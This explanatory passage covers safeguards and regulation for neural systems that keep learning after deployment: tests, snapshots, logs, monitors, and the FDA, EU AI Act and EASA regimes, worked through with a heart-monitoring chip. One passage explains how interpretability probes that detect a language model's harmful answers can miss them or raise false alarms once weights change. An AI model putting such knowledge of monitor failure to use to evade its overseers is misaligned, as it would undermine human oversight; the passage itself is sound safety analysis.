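| Tests before an update takes effect | Loss of the abilities tested | Anything the tests leave out | Stored examples, and energy to run them |
| Snapshots and rollback | Faults that someone notices later | Harm done before the rollback | Memory for each saved copy |
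| Logs | The cause of a failure, afterwards | They don't prevent the failure | Storage, and energy for writing |

A backup controller needs a safe action that it can always fall back on. For the F-15, that action was flying with the conventional controller. A door device could return to its factory weights, but if the owners had since installed a thick door, it would then miss every knock.

Monitors work best when a fault produces an unusual output. If a doorbell camera stops recognising visitors in raincoats, it sends no alert when one arrives, just as it sends none when nobody is at the door, so a monitor that checks only the camera's output can miss the fault. Constant monitoring can also reduce the energy savings of event-driven hardware, which come from leaving most of the chip idle.

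The object-recognition network on Loihi 2 used 0.05 millijoules for one prediction and one update together. As a rough estimate, testing it on 1,000 stored examples would therefore take up to 50 millijoules. If the chip ran this test after every update, testing would use up to 1,000 times as much energy as learning. Testing once every 1,000 updates would at most double the total energy use. Between tests, however, the chip would have to either use untested weights or keep using the old weights while a second copy learned, which takes more memory.

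Snapshots of this network would be small. Its 384,000 adjustable 8-bit weights take up 384 kilobytes, so a week of hourly snapshots would need about 65 megabytes. The device should keep several, because the latest one may already contain a fault by the time anyone notices. On an analogue chip, restoring a snapshot may not reproduce the earlier behaviour exactly.

A log with enough data to recalculate the weights would be much larger. At 30 frames per second, storing the 1,280 features of each frame at one byte each would take 3.3 gigabytes a day. Engineers could save space by logging only errors and large weight changes, but then they might not be able to trace a fault to the example that caused it.

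These safeguards also work at different speeds. A company could wait until the next morning to restore a camera's old weights, but the X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its controller began to oscillate. Machines that can fail that quickly need limits and automatic backups that act within a fraction of a second.

### Monitors fitted to old weights

A monitor can itself become outdated when the network changes. The two-weight network from the section on training has weights of 0.5 and 0.4, so for an input of 1, its first neuron outputs 0.5 and its second outputs 0.2. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the first neuron's output exceeds 0.8 would do so for inputs above 1.6.

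If learning changes the weights to 1.0 and 0.2, the network's final output stays the same for every input, because the product of the weights is still 0.2. But the first neuron now outputs 1.0 for an input of 1, so an ordinary input sets off the alarm. With weights of 0.25 and 0.8, the final output is still the same, but the alarm does not go off until the input exceeds 3.2. A test of the network's outputs would show no difference in either case, so the engineers would have to test the monitor as well.

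The F-15 team had a similar problem with the monitor that checked the networks' commands against limits. Before a fault, the networks gave only tiny commands, so the limits could be tight. After a fault, the networks had to give larger commands to compensate, and tight limits would have disconnected them just when the pilot needed them. The team therefore used different limits before a fault, during the first few seconds after it, and once the aircraft had settled. They could set these in advance because they knew which faults they would simulate.

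Some interpretability tools for language models could go out of date in the same way. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that developers train to detect patterns in a model's internal activity, such as signs that the model is about to give a harmful answer. If later learning changes how the model represents this information, the probe may miss it or raise false alarms. Researchers don't yet know how quickly this would happen in a model that learned continuously.

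Whether a probe still works after the weights change probably depends on which layers change. If the layers up to the one the probe reads stay fixed, the same text will produce the same activity there, and the probe will give the same result. But later layers could start to use that activity differently, so the result might no longer predict what the model will do. To find out, developers would need examples of the model's behaviour with its new weights, including the harmful behaviour the probe is meant to detect.

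## How do regulators treat systems that change after approval?

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product, but a device that keeps learning soon differs from the version they approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Union's AI Act both let makers have certain changes assessed in advance. European aviation guidance has so far covered only models that stay frozen after approval.

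### Approving a version or a procedure

Suppose a company sells 10,000 heart monitors, and each one changes its weights once a day. After a year, the monitors will have used 3.65 million sets of weights. No regulator could review them all, and most would differ very little from the previous day's. But a regulator can't ignore the changes either, because many small ones could add up and cause a monitor to miss a dangerous heartbeat.

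The regulator could require the company to freeze the weights or to apply again for each significant change. It could also assess the procedure that produces the weights, including the data, the learning rule, the limits and the tests, and accept whatever weights result. The company then has to go beyond good results from one monitor and show that the procedure produces acceptable monitors for many different users, including those whose data are unusual or wrongly labelled.

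### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA's version of this approach is the predetermined change control plan, which lets makers of medical devices make the changes it describes without applying again. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that they otherwise generally need a new submission for each significant change to an authorised device.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025 to replace a version from December 2024. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

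- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The method has to cover how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It should also set the pass marks in advance, so that the maker can't lower them after a disappointing result. For the impact assessment, the maker compares the device with and without each change and considers the combined effect of several changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the guidance as also covering labelling and the changes that still need a new submission. A heart monitor that learned to detect a different disease would normally need one, because its intended use would have changed.

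FDA guidance is not legally enforceable, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. But change control plans have had a basis in US law since December 2022, and a maker that departs significantly from its authorised plan needs a new submission. Many companies get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the law requires the company to compare its new device with the version of the older one that existed before any changes under the plan.

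The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, but the maker has to state whether a person will review a change before it takes effect, and whether all devices will get the same change or each will adapt separately. A device that learns from its own user changes automatically and separately from other devices. This combination is the hardest to assess because nobody checks the new weights before the patient relies on them. The device therefore has to run the plan's tests itself and reject any update that fails.

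There is still no well-documented case of an authorised device whose neural network keeps changing its weights in use. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that the AI software it had authorised so far was typically "locked", meaning that it did not change in use. But some devices on the market adapt in simpler ways. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump, for example, updates its estimate of the user's daily insulin needs each time the user replaces the disposable part, about every three days.

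### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after sale. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its maker) must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider may do the assessment itself or need an outside body to do it.

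Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 does not count changes as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

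A provider might declare that its heart monitor will detect at least 95% of dangerous rhythms. If the monitor adjusts its weights within the documented limits and still detects at least 95%, it needs no new assessment. If it learns in a way the provider did not plan and detection falls to 90%, the change is substantial.

The Act is less clear about how precisely a provider must describe changes in advance. A provider cannot list the weights that a monitor will learn from a future patient, but it can specify the learning rule, a range for each weight and a minimum level of performance. The Act gives no numbers for how tight these limits must be. An assessor could not check a description such as "the system will improve with use".

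Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs, as with the doorbell camera that stopped reporting visitors in raincoats. Developers must also take measures against any loops that remain.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data about a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Recital 155 explains that this monitoring should help providers deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to "learn" after sale. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

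These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

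### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach to machine learning in the second issue of a concept paper in March 2024. The paper covers offline learning, in which the model is "frozen" at the time of approval, "but not online learning processes". It does not ban systems that learn in flight, but their makers have no published route to approval and would have to work one out with the agency.

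EASA limits the use of even frozen models. Aviation engineers grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept no supervised learning in grades A and B, and will accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only in grade D. The agency plans to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

A draft international standard also permits only supervised offline learning and "limits risk by preventing online learning", according to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies writing it. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) likewise recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft remain fixed in use.

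In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. The announcement lists reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and advanced automation among the additions, but does not mention online learning. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow a system to learn in flight, because a controller can learn this way in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights.

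EASA is also writing formal rules. Its first proposal, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the public comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

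The AI Act affects aircraft only indirectly. Under Article 2 (in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory), only a few of the Act's articles apply to certain regulated products, including aircraft. EASA wrote its proposal in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes the requirement on feedback loops in systems that keep learning. Aviation rules therefore have to take account of that requirement. The Act's allowance for planned changes is in a different section, so EASA is not obliged to copy it.

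In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it." If a model learned in flight, each flight would add data to that process that nobody could have examined before approval. The same paper calls for configuration control, which includes keeping track of the exact version in use, but a maintenance engineer can't look up the version of a system that has changed since take-off.

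### One chip under three sets of rules

A chip that classifies heartbeats might have a frozen feature extractor that turns each short recording into 100 numbers, and a last layer that uses them to choose among ten heart rhythms. The chip adapts the last layer's 1,000 weights to each user.

One company puts the chip in a chest patch for heart patients and wants to sell it in the United States and the EU. Another puts it in a headset that warns pilots when their heartbeat suggests they are getting drowsy. None of the three regimes prescribes the details below, but a plausible plan might look like this:

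| | Patch, FDA | Patch, AI Act | Headset, EASA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the weights change in use? | Yes, as the authorised plan describes | Yes, as the technical documentation describes | No |
| What to fix in advance | Learning rule, weight limits, source of labels, pass mark | The same, and measures against feedback loops | All weights, and the conditions of use |
| What to log | Each update, its data and its test result | The same, and performance across all patches | The version in each headset, and its performance in use |
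| What to retest | New weights, before they take effect | The same, with a new assessment after a substantial modification | The whole model, before each new release |

The patch's maker could specify to the FDA that the chip learns only from recordings that a clinic has labelled, updates at most once a night, and never moves a weight more than 0.1 from its factory value. Before using new weights, the chip would test them on 500 stored recordings, half of which contain dangerous rhythms. Because the feature extractor never changes, the chip can store each recording as 100 one-byte numbers, so the whole test set takes up 50 kilobytes.

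Suppose the factory weights detect 243 of the 250 dangerous rhythms. The plan could require every later version to detect at least 240. A rule that allowed each version one more miss than the previous version would be much weaker, because thirty updates could all pass and together add thirty misses.

Before applying, the maker would also have to test the learning procedure on recordings from many patients and report the worst results as well as the average, because an average can hide large losses for some users. The test should include wrong labels and patients whose disease develops slowly enough for the patch to adapt to it.

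The log takes little storage for a chip this small. At one byte per weight, a daily copy of the last layer takes 1 kilobyte, or 365 kilobytes a year.

Most of this material could also go into the technical documentation for the AI Act, but the patch has a feedback loop that the maker would need to fix. If the patch sends the clinic only the recordings it flags as dangerous, the clinic never sees the dangerous ones it misses, so the patch can't learn from them. The maker could have every patch send one randomly chosen unflagged recording per week. If each recording takes one minute to label, 10,000 patches would require about 167 hours of clinic staff time a week.

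Under EASA's guidance, the headset's maker would have to finish training before approval. It could collect recordings from many pilots, train a single model and freeze it, then use data from flights to train the next version on the ground. The maker could also include 20 versions of the model's last layer, all tested in advance and taking up only 20 kilobytes in total. Before take-off, each pilot could choose the version that works best, so the headset could suit different pilots without changing any weights. EASA would still have to accept this choice as part of the design.

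### Too strict or too trusting?

A rule that excludes all online learning can block useful adaptation. It treats a controller with ten tightly limited weights the same as a deep network that retrains itself, though engineers can analyse the first far more thoroughly. NASA's learning F-15 would have fallen outside EASA's guidance despite its weight limits and backup controller. The policy could also perpetuate itself, because regulators want experience with online learning before they approve it, and operators can't gain that experience with unapproved systems.

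SAE International and EUROCAE reply in their slides that the limits guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Industry also seems to be applying little pressure so far. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an engineer named Ford says of his company's systems, "They don't learn on the aircraft." Companies can also gather experience without approval for online learning by letting a second copy of the model learn during flights while the aircraft uses only the frozen copy's output. The case for caution is strong for flight controls, where a fault can destroy an aircraft within seconds, but weaker for a headset that only gives advice, as long as pilots don't come to rely on it.

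Others worry that change control plans trust the maker too much. The maker writes the plan, chooses the tests and runs them, and the regulator never sees most of the resulting weights. Responding to an early FDA proposal for such plans, Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues argued in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019) that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment than on planning for future changes.

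The FDA does review each plan before the device goes on sale, and can reject it if the tests are too weak. Monitoring also can't replace testing, because it finds a fault only after patients have been exposed, sometimes long after. Suppose one in 1,000 recordings from the patches contains a dangerous rhythm. The 10,000 random recordings that the clinics check each week would then include about 0.3 missed cases if the patches detect 97% of these rhythms, and about one if detection falls to 90%. The clinics would need many weeks to notice the difference. If only one patient's patch had gone wrong, its single recording per week would almost certainly never reveal the fault.

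The patch therefore needs the nightly test to catch faults in individual devices, and monitoring to catch problems the maker didn't foresee. The AI Act requires monitoring even when the provider has planned the changes in advance, which answers part of Babic and colleagues' criticism. A regulator could go further by choosing some of the test recordings itself and keeping them secret from the maker.

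How much a regulator can rely on a plan also depends on what the system can learn. The patch can only choose among ten rhythms, so its maker can test for every kind of mistake. A language model that updated its weights in use would be much harder to cover with a plan, because training on a narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions, and no list of planned changes would include those effects.
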